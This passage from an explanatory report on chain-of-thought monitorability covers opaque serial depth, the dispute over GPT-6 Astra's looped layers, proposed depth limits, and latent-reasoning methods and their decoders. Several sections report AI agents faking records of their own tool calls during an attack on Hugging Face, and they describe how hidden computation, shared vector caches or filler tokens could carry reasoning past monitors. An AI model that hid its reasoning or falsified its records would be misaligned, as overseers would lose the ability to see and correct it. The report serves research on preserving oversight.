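Designs differ in what they put in a layer, which limits the obvious method of counting layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, March 2026) proposes a more general measure. It defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through an interpretable bottleneck, a point that information can pass only in a form people can read.

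The measure counts only steps that have to wait for one another. Suppose the purchasing assistant has to add up 64 line totals. This takes 63 additions, but it can do 32 of them at once, then 16, and so on, finishing in six rounds. If the price on each line depends on the result of the line before, it has to work through the lines one at a time. A wide network can do the first job with little depth, but the second needs either a deep network or written intermediate results. If widely believed conjectures hold, low-depth circuits also cannot solve certain planning problems.

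To calculate the depth, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the whole system as one circuit, including the loop that feeds each written token back in. Each gate in the circuit either combines two numbers, for instance by adding them, or transforms a single number. They mark the readable nodes, usually the tokens of the prompt and the tokens the model writes, and look for the longest path that avoids them. Since many circuits compute the same function $f$, the definition uses the shallowest:

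$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{length}(P)$$

Here $C$ is a circuit that computes $f$, and $P$ is a path through it. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the network's parameter count. Without that condition, a huge lookup table would give almost any network a small depth. The system's opaque serial depth is the largest value of $\mathrm{Depth}$ among its readable nodes, where each node is treated as a function of the readable nodes that feed into it.

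The paper's worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, which makes 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four values by weights at the same time (1 step), adds the results in pairs (2 steps) and applies the ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
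- The output multiplies four values by weights (1 step) and adds them in pairs (2 steps), which makes 3.

The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable, so researchers add up the network's ordinary operations to get an upper bound on its depth. For the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open-weight model family, the bound is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the context. With a full context of 32,768 tokens, this comes to 4,490. The 27-billion-parameter version has 62 layers instead of 26, and its bound at full context is 11,662. Each layer adds a little under 200 steps, and the length of the text adds very little.

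The researchers also released a program that computes a bound from a model's code in seconds, even before the model is trained. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the ones they worked out by hand.

### How depth grows in different architectures

The differences between architectures are much larger than those between sizes of Gemma. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the length of the vectors, $T$ the number of tokens in the context, and $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of reasoning steps. The last column applies each formula to a hypothetical model with 60 layers, vectors of length 4,096, a context of 131,072 tokens and 10,000 reasoning steps. The formulas leave out constant factors, so only the rough ratios are meaningful.

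| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ | 1,740 |
| Recurrent network | $(L + T)\log D$ | 1.6 million |
| Continuous latent reasoning | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ | 17.4 million |
| Persistent unreadable memory | No limit in these terms | No limit |

In a standard transformer, a chain of computation that doesn't pass through a token can span at most the model's $L$ layers, because information can return to the first layer only as a token. Within a layer, the operations with the most sequential steps are sums over the vector or the context. Adding terms in pairs takes about as many rounds as the base-2 logarithm of the number of terms, so doubling the context adds only about one round to each sum over the context.

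A recurrent network updates a hidden state at every token and passes it to the next, so the depth of hidden computation can grow in proportion to the length of the text. Writing readable tokens doesn't reduce this depth, because the hidden state bypasses them. Some recurrent designs, such as Mamba-type models, normally run one token at a time but have an equivalent parallel calculation. Their depth is lower than token-by-token operation suggests, because the definition counts the shallowest version.

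In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its last vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. Each reasoning step adds the depth of a whole forward pass, and the model produces nothing readable until the reasoning ends. This is why the invented model's depth is 10,000 times that of the standard transformer.

Persistent memory keeps the limit in place if it is stored as readable text, but removes it if the model stores vectors, reads them in a later session, works on them and writes new ones back. The depth of computation between readable steps then depends on how many times the model has repeated this cycle, which could be any number.

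### What counts as readable

All of these figures depend on which nodes someone marks as readable, and there is no precise test for readability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two approaches. Researchers can check whether a node's content lets them answer questions about the model's reasoning, as monitorability tests do. They can also ask how far the node was trained to imitate human text and how far it was trained for something else, such as usefulness in solving hard problems.

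The depth measure depends on whether the reasoning text counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think the chains of thought of current reasoning models are probably still readable enough to count, but that a lot more RL could change this. If the invented transformer's reasoning text stopped counting as readable, its depth would jump from 1,740 to 17.4 million with no change to its architecture, and nobody could predict when this would happen.

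In September 2026, researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed a stricter rule about architecture and a looser one about training, and they published the proposal as a paper in November. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) counts a node as readable if it is natural-language-rooted, which requires three things. The model must have learned in pretraining to produce human-understandable material at that node, which can include code and images as well as prose. Practically every output it can produce there must have a meaning that comes from pretraining, so a developer can't add thousands of new tokens and let RL determine what they mean. The developer also must not retrain the system to treat the tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its internal vectors.

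The two groups disagree about models that pass forward a weighted mixture of possible next tokens instead of picking one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the mixture as readable, because it consists of ordinary tokens and experiments suggest that only a few of the possible readings matter. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because pretraining did not include such mixtures. Whether the mixture counts as readable changes the depth of a 10,000-step trace by a factor of 10,000.

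Under Redwood's rule, ordinary RL never makes a node unreadable. The drifted supplier trace counts as fully readable, and so would a trace in a private code that developed during RL. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a developer to know a model's depth before paying to train it, which is impossible if depth depends on how the text turns out. Requiring the text to stay legible would also tempt developers to train directly on the trace, with the risks that Baker and colleagues demonstrated. Sheffield and colleagues also suspect that keeping depth low will make it easier to prevent RL from making the text illegible.

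This is a reasonable division of labour, as long as nobody takes a low depth as evidence that the trace is legible. Even if every node is readable, the reasoning as a whole may not be. For example, a text diffusion model can have a low depth under both definitions, but it revises a whole passage at once, and one draft may give the answer as 8 and the next as 7 with no reason for the change.

Sheffield and colleagues also count steps differently. Their gates can apply any function to two 32-bit values, which lets several operations merge into one. For a standard transformer with context length $S$ and vectors of length $d$, they give the approximation

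$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Their detailed bound for the smallest Gemma 3 is 1,954, less than half of Google DeepMind's 4,490 for the same network. A bare figure therefore says little, and they recommend stating a model's depth as a multiple of that of a public model, with the same method for both.

The count can also be misleading. Much of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high depth comes from a repeated normalisation of 16 numbers, which takes about 100 steps and occurs twice in each of 61 layers, for a total of about 12,200 steps. Such a small calculation with no learned parameters couldn't contain a plan, and Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. They are more worried about Kimi-K3, whose partly recurrent layers also raise its depth, but they would be more worried still if it had reached that depth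 by stacking ordinary layers.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The measure became a public issue in September 2026. Days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (The Information, 2026) reported that a technique that improved the model's performance would also make less of its thinking visible. The technique, called recurrent depth or looping, runs the same layers several times before the model produces a token. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI used it for part of the network.

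In a simple example from Astral Codex Ten, data pass through a four-layer network in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. The network stores only four layers of weights, but the data go through eight layers of processing. Looping therefore adds depth without the memory that extra layers would need, although extra layers would add more capability because they also hold new knowledge.

Several researchers objected immediately. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. Others told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since competitors might copy the technique and take it further.

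Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra is very different from a model that reasons for thousands of steps in vectors. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, which quotes the reply, finds it largely reassuring and guesses that Astra makes three or four loops. It also argues that 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once. This seems right, and it means critics were wrong to treat looping itself as a breach.

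The reply sounds more reassuring than it is because it uses GPT-4 as the baseline. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models just before Astra were no deeper than GPT-4, and perhaps somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. Among open-weight models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If that continues, the researchers expect depth to rise by about 22% a year, so a doubling would normally take more than three years.

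Doubling a model's layers could also have a large effect. In one set of experiments with open-weight models, a model needed only 1.3 times as many layers to double its time horizon (the length of task it can do) without writing out a chain of thought. At that rate, doubling the layers would lengthen the horizon about sixfold. The researchers have little confidence in the exact figure, and repeating old layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

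Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection. OpenAI may have chosen a low number of loops for now and may be able to raise it later with little or no retraining. There is a precedent in Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter research model that averaged 32 loops in training and could make good use of 64 afterwards. Pachocki's statement describes the current number of loops, so it doesn't answer this objection.

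*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (MBaert, 2026) points out that a limit on loops per token bounds the depth of hidden computation only if the stored vectors from different loops stay separate. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but, to save memory, keeps only five slots for their vectors. The sixth loop then overwrites the first loop's slot. When the next token starts its first loop, it reads what the previous token computed in its sixth and continues from there. Each token therefore adds about five loops to one hidden chain of computation, so a thousand tokens of meaningless filler could carry a calculation about 5,000 loops long.

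OpenAI has not published how Astra stores these vectors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition would count the long chain in full, so Pachocki's figure would rule it out if he used that definition. MBaert also tested models on long chains of arithmetic without written reasoning, and Astra managed chains about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model. When MBaert changed the operations to make statistical shortcuts harder, Astra's chains were still about three times as long. These results show that Astra can do a lot of unwritten serial work, but they don't show how it does it. A commenter notes that if Astra did share vectors in this way, OpenAI's public statements would come close to lies.

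OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability to other causes. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons why monitoring is weakening in general, none of them architectural: models are gaining control over their own reasoning, pretraining has improved, and models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that the company has to supervise. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also rejects looping as the explanation. He argues that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so needs to write out less reasoning. He notes that GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using fewer.

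*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* replies that the decline is larger than the trend in capability would predict, so something else must have contributed, possibly looping. Part of the evidence for this is a test by the UK's AI Security Institute whose questions Astra may have seen in training. OpenAI's study in November found that some architectural changes increase what a model can do without a chain of thought. The most likely explanation is that looping contributed to the decline but better pretraining contributed more. Training the same model with and without loops would show how much looping contributed, but only OpenAI can do that.

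### Longer text instead of deeper networks

A developer who limits the serial computation a model does between readable steps can gain capability by letting the model write out longer reasoning. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model reasoning at length can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and that the smaller one is easier to monitor. However, the smaller model uses more computation in total.

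Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and one with 100 billion needs 6,000. Computation per token is roughly proportional to active parameters, so the smaller model uses about 1.5 times as much computation in total. The user also waits for six times as many tokens, although each takes less time. But a monitor gets six times as much text to read. If depth is proportional to the fourth root of the parameters, as it roughly is in open-weight models, the smaller model also has about 30% fewer layers for hidden steps before each token.

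This finding weakens Raschka's comparison. If longer reasoning is easier to monitor at equal capability, then Sol's shorter traces may well make it somewhat harder to monitor than Luna, regardless of architecture. The traces are shorter for a harmless reason, but they still give a monitor less to read.

Guan and colleagues tested models from 2025, so their results may not hold for later ones. On the hardest problems, a small model may not catch up with a larger one however much it writes. On easy problems, a model that can answer within its layers may fill the extra tokens with text it doesn't need, as the models with token budgets did. Guan and colleagues also found a way to get more text only where it would help a monitor. They ask the model follow-up questions and show the monitor the reasoning it writes in reply. This takes less compute than making every trace longer, but the new reasoning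 may be a justification after the fact.

Looping, by contrast, increases the computation a model can do between readable steps. With a fixed computation budget, every extra loop leaves less for generating tokens. Developers will choose whichever mix performs best, because they have no commercial reason to favour readable text.

### A depth limit as a design rule

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning until other methods of reading a model offer similar insight. The recommendation is notable because it comes from an industry body, but all else is rarely equal in practice. With a depth limit, a company can express this preference as a number and check a design against it before training.

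Such a limit would probably reduce performance only slightly at present. No open-weight reasoning model exceeds a depth of 17,000 by Sheffield and colleagues' count, and depth has barely grown in recent years. An AI-compiled literature summary in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* suggests that larger looped models have used fewer loops than Huginn did. Ouro used four, and Loopie, the largest at 20 billion parameters, used two. If a few loops provide most of the benefit, a limit that allows them would sacrifice little performance. Nobody outside the frontier companies knows whether this holds at their scale, and the limit would sacrifice much more if continuous latent reasoning began to outperform text.

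Choosing the limit is harder. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, has asked experts in circuit complexity about arguments of this kind, and so far they think that a depth limit guarantees much only if it is very low, and that a limit in the hundreds is not a real bound. Irving was probably counting layers, and frontier models already have around a hundred. The theorems about what shallow circuits can't do apply to problems whose size grows indefinitely, and they don't establish that a particular plot needs more than 5,000 steps.

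The thresholds people suggest also depend on how they count serial operations. The safety researcher Fabien Roger once proposed that a model relies mainly on text if no hidden path exceeds 100,000 serial operations. He put a forward pass of GPT-3 at about 400 operations, which would permit 250 loops. Sheffield and colleagues' formula gives the same network a depth of about 8,000, which would permit only 12 loops.

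A model may also need little hidden reasoning to do harm. In the Hugging Face incident, agents faked the records of their own tool calls. A model that can devise such a trick without writing out its reasoning doesn't have to hide a whole plan, because it can use the faked calls to do more reasoning unobserved. By one rough estimate, however, a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage.

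A depth limit therefore works best against large jumps. It would stop a developer from switching unnoticed to continuous latent reasoning or unreadable memory, which multiply depth by thousands. It wouldn't prevent drift in the wording, encoded reasoning, or the trend Pachocki describes, in which each generation does more with the same depth. To cover Greenblatt's dial, the limit should apply to the greatest depth at which the model performs well, including after a little fine-tuning, and not just to the setting in use.

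Outsiders can't check any of this unless companies disclose it, and OpenAI's system card for Astra doesn't describe the model's architecture. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies publish the rough distribution of opaque serial depth across all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. This would include internal prototypes, because bad designs are easier to abandon early. Companies would also publish their evidence on monitorability for outside experts to review, and a policy on how they weigh performance against monitoring when choosing an architecture.

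An outside evaluator would have to verify the depth figures but wouldn't necessarily need to see the design. Redwood Research suggests that interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements could be enough. This protects trade secrets, but it works only if employees feel free to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had publicly supported Pachocki's account of Astra's depth. Understanding AI reports that Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, but that he believes the real reason was his warnings about monitorability. OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions.

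Disclosure alone doesn't remove the incentive to increase depth. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes a coordination problem in which every company might be better off if all kept readable architectures, but each fears that a rival will gain by switching. Whether a voluntary agreement is enough or governments have to step in depends on how much a company loses by holding back. Published depth figures would at least let companies check whether others were keeping to an agreement.

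Some people would prefer companies to commit to a level of monitorability and choose the architecture themselves. A commenter on *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" is a nickname for latent reasoning) argues that tests alone would overestimate safety, and suggests a commitment that covers both monitorability and architecture. The case for covering both is strong because they fail in different ways. A model can behave well in a test it recognises, but it can't change its own depth. Tests are still useful because a model can learn to do much more with the layers it already has, which wouldn't change its depth figure but did show up in Astra's results without a chain of thought.

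## Hybrid designs that combine hidden-state reasoning with text

A depth limit rules out architectures that reason for long stretches in vectors. A hybrid allows some reasoning in vectors but alternates it with text. This could keep some of the speed of reasoning in vectors and still let a monitor follow the reasoning, if the text covers the important steps or someone can translate the hidden ones.

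### Two ways to reason without words

Coconut, a 2024 method for continuous latent reasoning, feeds the model's last hidden state back in as its next input instead of a token. After a fixed number of these steps, often six, a marker switches the model back to text and it writes the answer.

Coconut trains a model to do this in stages. The purchasing assistant would first train on solutions with every step written out. Each later stage would replace one more written step with a hidden one, starting from the first, until only the answer remained in words. CODI, a later method, trains one model to reason both in hidden steps and in writing, and pushes the hidden version's vectors at a key token towards those of the written version.

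Huginn, the looped research model, repeats layers instead. It has two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after. With 32 loops, each token gets 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of processing. Huginn writes a token after each round of loops, whereas Coconut can take many hidden steps in a row. More loops don't always help. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) trained a small model with 2 to 16 loops and found that its accuracy stayed flat from 6 loops to 64.

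To compare hidden and written reasoning, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model in four ways. The token counts include hidden steps:

| Method | Grade-school arithmetic | Tokens | ProsQA (logic) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 30.1% | 4.2 | 87.8% | 8.6 |
| Written reasoning | 59.4% | 29.7 | 95.2% | 42.6 |
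| Coconut | 35.7% | 10.2 | 97.6% | 14.7 |
| CODI | 56.0% | 13.2 | 99.0% | 17.7 |

On arithmetic, CODI used 56% fewer tokens than written reasoning and scored 3.4 points lower, while Coconut did little better than answering immediately. In ProsQA, a model must work out which invented category something belongs to from a list of rules such as "every vumpus is a gerpus". Both hidden-state methods scored higher than written reasoning on this task, but later tests showed that they hardly needed their hidden steps to do so.

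### Alternating hidden and written steps

In *SpiralThinker*, Piao and Park (2025) describe a model that alternates between hidden and written reasoning steps. They first trained it on fully written solutions, then replaced every other step with five or six placeholder positions. At a hidden step, the model runs a forward pass, takes the final vectors at the placeholders, and feeds them back as inputs for another pass. It repeats this three to five times, depending on the task, and then writes the next step in words. The method combines Coconut's feedback with repeated computation like Huginn's.

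In one test problem, Claire eats a 3-egg omelette every morning, and the task is to find how many dozens of eggs she eats in four weeks. The reference solution has three steps: 3 × 7 = 21, 21 × 4 = 84, and 84 / 12 = 7. SpiralThinker takes a hidden step, writes 21 × 4 = 84, takes another hidden step and answers 7. A reader can easily work out the two calculations missing from the text.

The gaps are harder to fill when an argument is made in words. When asked whether amoebas can get cancer, the model wrote that cancer arises from abnormal cell growth and division, and later concluded that amoebas can't get it. That conclusion depends on the premise that amoebas have only one cell, which the text leaves out. Both sentences are legible, but their coverage of the reasoning is poor.

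Piao and Park compared SpiralThinker with a text-only version of the same 1-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Method | Accuracy | Written tokens | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school arithmetic | Text only | 62.0% | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| | SpiralThinker | 56.6% | 14.0 | 22.5 |
| ProsQA | Text only | 97.6% | 44.7 | 44.7 |
| | SpiralThinker | 99.4% | 33.6 | 44.9 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | Text only | 64.2% | 77.1 | 77.1 |
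| | SpiralThinker | 63.3% | 39.8 | 46.2 |

On arithmetic, the hybrid generated 54% fewer tokens but used only 26% fewer forward passes, and its accuracy fell by 5.5 points. On ProsQA, it saved no computation. The StrategyQA result looks best, since the hybrid answered only two fewer questions correctly out of 229, but the test is small.

At the scale Piao and Park tested, a constraint that should make hidden states easier to interpret also improved accuracy. During training, they penalised differences between the model's vectors at the end of a hidden step and those of a frozen text-only copy at the end of the corresponding written step. On arithmetic, the penalty alone added 3.2 points, repeating the hidden computation without it added 0.2, and the two together added 11.1.

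### Forcing the model back into text

SpiralThinker learned from examples when to alternate between hidden and written steps, and further training could change that pattern. Piao and Park suggest letting a future model decide when hidden reasoning is worthwhile. As with written hand-overs, a developer who wants the model to put its reasoning into words regularly should instead have the software require a written step after a set number of hidden ones.

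SpiralThinker has the same leak as MEMENTO, because later steps can still use vectors from earlier hidden steps. The purchasing assistant could register the manager's preference in one hidden step, write a sentence about delivery times, and use the preference in the next hidden step. To prevent this, the software would have to rebuild the model's state from the words alone each time the model returns to text, as Delethink does.

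DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model with 26 billion parameters, comes close to this arrangement. It starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises all of them together up to 48 times, though usually 12 to 16. Each revision passes the current tokens and one vector per position to the next. Once a canvas is finished, the model adds the text to its prompt and starts a new canvas with the vectors reset to zero.

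Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, tested whether readable tokens could replace the vectors. For a position with predicted scores $\ell$ for each token, the vector is

$$s = \mathrm{softmax}(\ell)\,W_E$$

where $W_E$ holds one embedding, a vector that represents a token, in each row. The vector is thus an average of all the embeddings, weighted by how probable the model considers each token. The researchers kept the weights of the eight most probable tokens and made all the others equal, which removed almost everything else the vector could convey. Performance on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks did not fall. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3% worked as well. Under that rule, even in the earliest revisions, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled a word that ended up at or near that position.

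This is better evidence than a plausible translation, because the model did just as well when it had little besides those tokens to use. A developer could leave the restriction on permanently. If the remaining tokens count as readable, the model's opaque serial depth is 1.1 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model, instead of 28.6 times. But the exact weights of the tokens could still carry information that a list of words doesn't show.

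DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were about equally monitorable on the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, although DiffusionGemma wrote shorter reasoning. But long answers span many canvases, and reasoning passes from one canvas to the next only as text, so the scores are weaker evidence of what happens within a canvas.

Within a canvas, the model can use a word and then erase it. Engels and colleagues asked it to continue a number sequence but replace any final digit 3 with "Gold". The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and then changed it to "Gold". In another case, asked to give an answer before its reasoning, the model wrote 9, filled in the reasoning, and then changed the answer to 8. The finished text shows neither the erased digit nor the order in which the model wrote, so a monitor would need the intermediate canvases.

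### Training hidden states to decode into steps

A developer can also train each hidden state so that a decoder can turn it into a written step. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, attach a second language model during training. From the hidden state $z_k$ alone, it has to write step $k$ of the reference solution, whose tokens are $y_{k,1}, y_{k,2}$ and so on. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\sum_k \sum_t \log p(y_{k,t} \mid z_k, y_{k,1}, \ldots, y_{k,t-1})$$

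The decoder's loss is low when the decoder assigns high probability to each correct token. Training adds this loss to the usual loss on the final answer, and both affect the hidden states. The trained model doesn't need the decoder to answer, but a monitor can still use the decoder.

The method makes Coconut's training more stable. When Wei and colleagues increased the number of hidden states to five, accuracy in one run collapsed to 12.5%. The states had become nearly identical, and projecting them onto the vocabulary gave mostly numbers, without the plus and minus signs needed to combine them. Adding the decoder's loss kept training stable at 8 and 16 hidden states. On arithmetic with GPT-2, it raised Coconut's accuracy from 36.6% to 44.8%, compared with 42.7% for written reasoning, which used more than twice as many tokens. CODI gained 0.6 points on GPT-2 and 3.0 on an 8-billion-parameter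 Llama model.

Ouali and colleagues build the hidden states out of written solutions from the start. In their system, FLaRe, an encoder compresses a solution into eight vectors and a decoder learns to restore the text. A separate model then learns to produce such vectors from the question alone. It uses flow matching, which starts from random noise $\epsilon$ and moves towards a valid code $\bar z$ along the line

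$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,\bar z$$

as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The model learns which direction to move in, takes up to 20 steps in the main experiments, and answers from the resulting vectors.

On grade-school arithmetic, the decoded text contained every intermediate result from the reference solution, in the right order, for 48.6% of questions. The test is strict because a correct solution by another route counts as a failure. Reading the hidden states through the model's own vocabulary succeeded on 38.5% of questions for CODI and 19.1% for Coconut.

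The decoder can also make hidden reasoning look better than it is. Ouali and colleagues trained it on deliberately corrupted vectors so that it would tolerate small errors, and it can turn an imperfect hidden state into a well-formed solution. With 20 steps, 62.6% of the decoded solutions reached the right answer, while the model itself answered 59.1% of questions correctly. With a single step, the model answered 56.7% correctly but only 36.6% of the decoded solutions were right, so a monitor would see many faulty solutions alongside correct answers.

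With two steps, the model took 68 milliseconds per question and scored 57.4%, compared with 267 milliseconds and 59.3% for written reasoning. Taking 20 steps and decoding the result took 959 milliseconds, about 3.6 times as long as written reasoning. A monitor that had to approve every answer before release would therefore eliminate the speed advantage, but it could decode only a sample or check the answers later.

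### Attaching a decoder afterwards

The decoder that takes the least compute compares a hidden state with the vector for each token in the model's own vocabulary and lists the closest matches. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried this on a problem about someone who spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus. The top matches for Coconut's hidden states included 30, 40 and 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer.

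To do this at scale, they searched the ten closest tokens at each position for a complete reference solution, requiring every number to appear before any result that depended on it. On arithmetic, where the models needed their hidden steps, the search succeeded for 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model. These figures are generous because the search starts from a known solution and has several candidates to choose from at each step.

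Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a version that doesn't need the reference solution. It proposes possible steps, then changes the prompt and checks whether the tokens decoded from the hidden states change as each step predicts. This version found a verified trace for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. It therefore works least often on the cases that matter most for monitoring, although failure to find a trace could serve as a warning.

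In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters. They found that a linear map, which multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix, could predict from the hidden states the internal state of a text-reasoning model at the end of a written step. They describe the hidden states as faithful encodings of the reasoning, but the map produces another vector, which people can't read either. When the researchers projected the hidden states onto the vocabulary, the top token was right only 38% of the time.

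A more ambitious decoder writes whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a pair of language models for this at Anthropic. One turns an internal vector $h$ into a text explanation $z$, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the text. Training minimises the average of

$$\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

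where AR is the model that does the rebuilding. The explanations end up accounting for 60% to 80% of the variation in the vectors. Nothing in this objective requires readable text, and the pair could develop a private code, as with the information reward. The researchers discourage this by first training both models on ordinary summaries and by using a KL penalty.

The method helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a large production model, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers. The explanations usually get the general theme right, but they also contain false details, such as a king whom the text never mentions.

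The researchers also tested whether an explanation described something that affected the output. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", they edited the explanation to refer to a mouse and added the resulting difference to the model's internal vector. When the added difference was strong enough, the output changed as intended about half the time, sometimes with odd phrasing. The explanations therefore have some causal connection to behaviour, but a monitor can't treat them as an exact record of the model's plan.

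### When the answer ignores the hidden reasoning

A hidden state can contain a correct intermediate result that the model never uses. The simplest test for this is to remove the hidden steps. On ProsQA and another logic test, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that Coconut and CODI almost always gave the same answer with no hidden steps, while text models needed 47% to 98% of their written steps. They then trained models on the same data that could answer immediately, reason in text or reason in hidden states. On the logic tests, hidden reasoning was now almost exactly as accurate as answering immediately, so most of its earlier advantage had probably come from training on worked solutions.

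*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) extends this criticism to patterns in hidden states. It examines a claim that Coconut explores several paths through a logic problem at once. A control model that used fixed placeholders instead of feeding its hidden states back in showed the same pattern. On arithmetic, intermediate results were easier to decode from that control than from CODI. Decodable numbers alone are therefore poor evidence that a model reasons in its hidden states.

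The hidden steps matter on some tasks. When Aswal and colleagues removed them on arithmetic, Coconut's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% and CODI's from 41.8% to 25.6%. But a version of Coconut trained with a less orderly curriculum improved from 30.8% to 39.1% without them. Removal is also an imperfect test, because it puts a model in an unfamiliar situation and can prompt it to solve the problem another way. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) instead replaces the hidden states with uninformative ones. In each of four models that reason about images, at least one kind of replacement left accuracy roughly unchanged.

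A more direct test is to edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes to match. Ouali and colleagues did this with pairs of problems that differ in one number. In one example, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the model has to work out how old he will be in three years. The answer is 21, or 19 if Ann is 8. The researchers ran the model on the version where Ann is 8, saved its hidden states, and inserted them while the model answered the version where Ann is 9. An answer of 19 means that the model followed the inserted reasoning.

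With written reasoning, the answer followed on 97.2% of 824 pairs, compared with 37.3% for FLaRe, 31.8% for CODI and 7.3% for Coconut. Part of the gap exists because the models often solve the changed problem incorrectly, so the inserted reasoning is already wrong. On pairs where a model could solve both versions, the rates were 76.1% for FLaRe, 68.4% for CODI and 19.2% for Coconut.

For pairs where the edit changed an intermediate result, Ouali and colleagues also checked whether the decoded text showed the new value:

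| Model | Text shows new value | Answer follows | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 44.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| CODI | 24.8% | 40.3% | 16.1% |
| FLaRe | 81.5% | 44.1% | 41.8% |

Coconut often shows a monitor a value that doesn't affect its answer. CODI's answer often depends on hidden content that doesn't appear in the decoded tokens. FLaRe does much better, but in about 40% of cases its text shows the new value and its answer is still something else, mostly because of errors later in the reasoning.

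Chang and colleagues' interventions also weaken their claim that hidden states faithfully encode the reasoning. Removing every hidden state changed only 10.7% of answers. Transplanting the hidden states from another problem changed 2.5%, compared with 95.0% for transplanted text. Pushing an early hidden state in the direction that made the correct answer more likely changed 24.1%. This shows that the state can influence the answer, but not that the model normally relies on it, because the researchers used the correct answer to choose the direction.

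Even a perfect result on Ann's age would not show that a decoder is adequate for safety monitoring, because these tests use arithmetic, where the intermediate results are known. A decoder trained only on arithmetic could translate the purchasing assistant's price comparison correctly but miss the influence of the manager's preference. To test for this, researchers would have to plant such an influence, confirm that it changes the assistant's choice, and check whether the decoder reports it.

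### Larger models and training on answers

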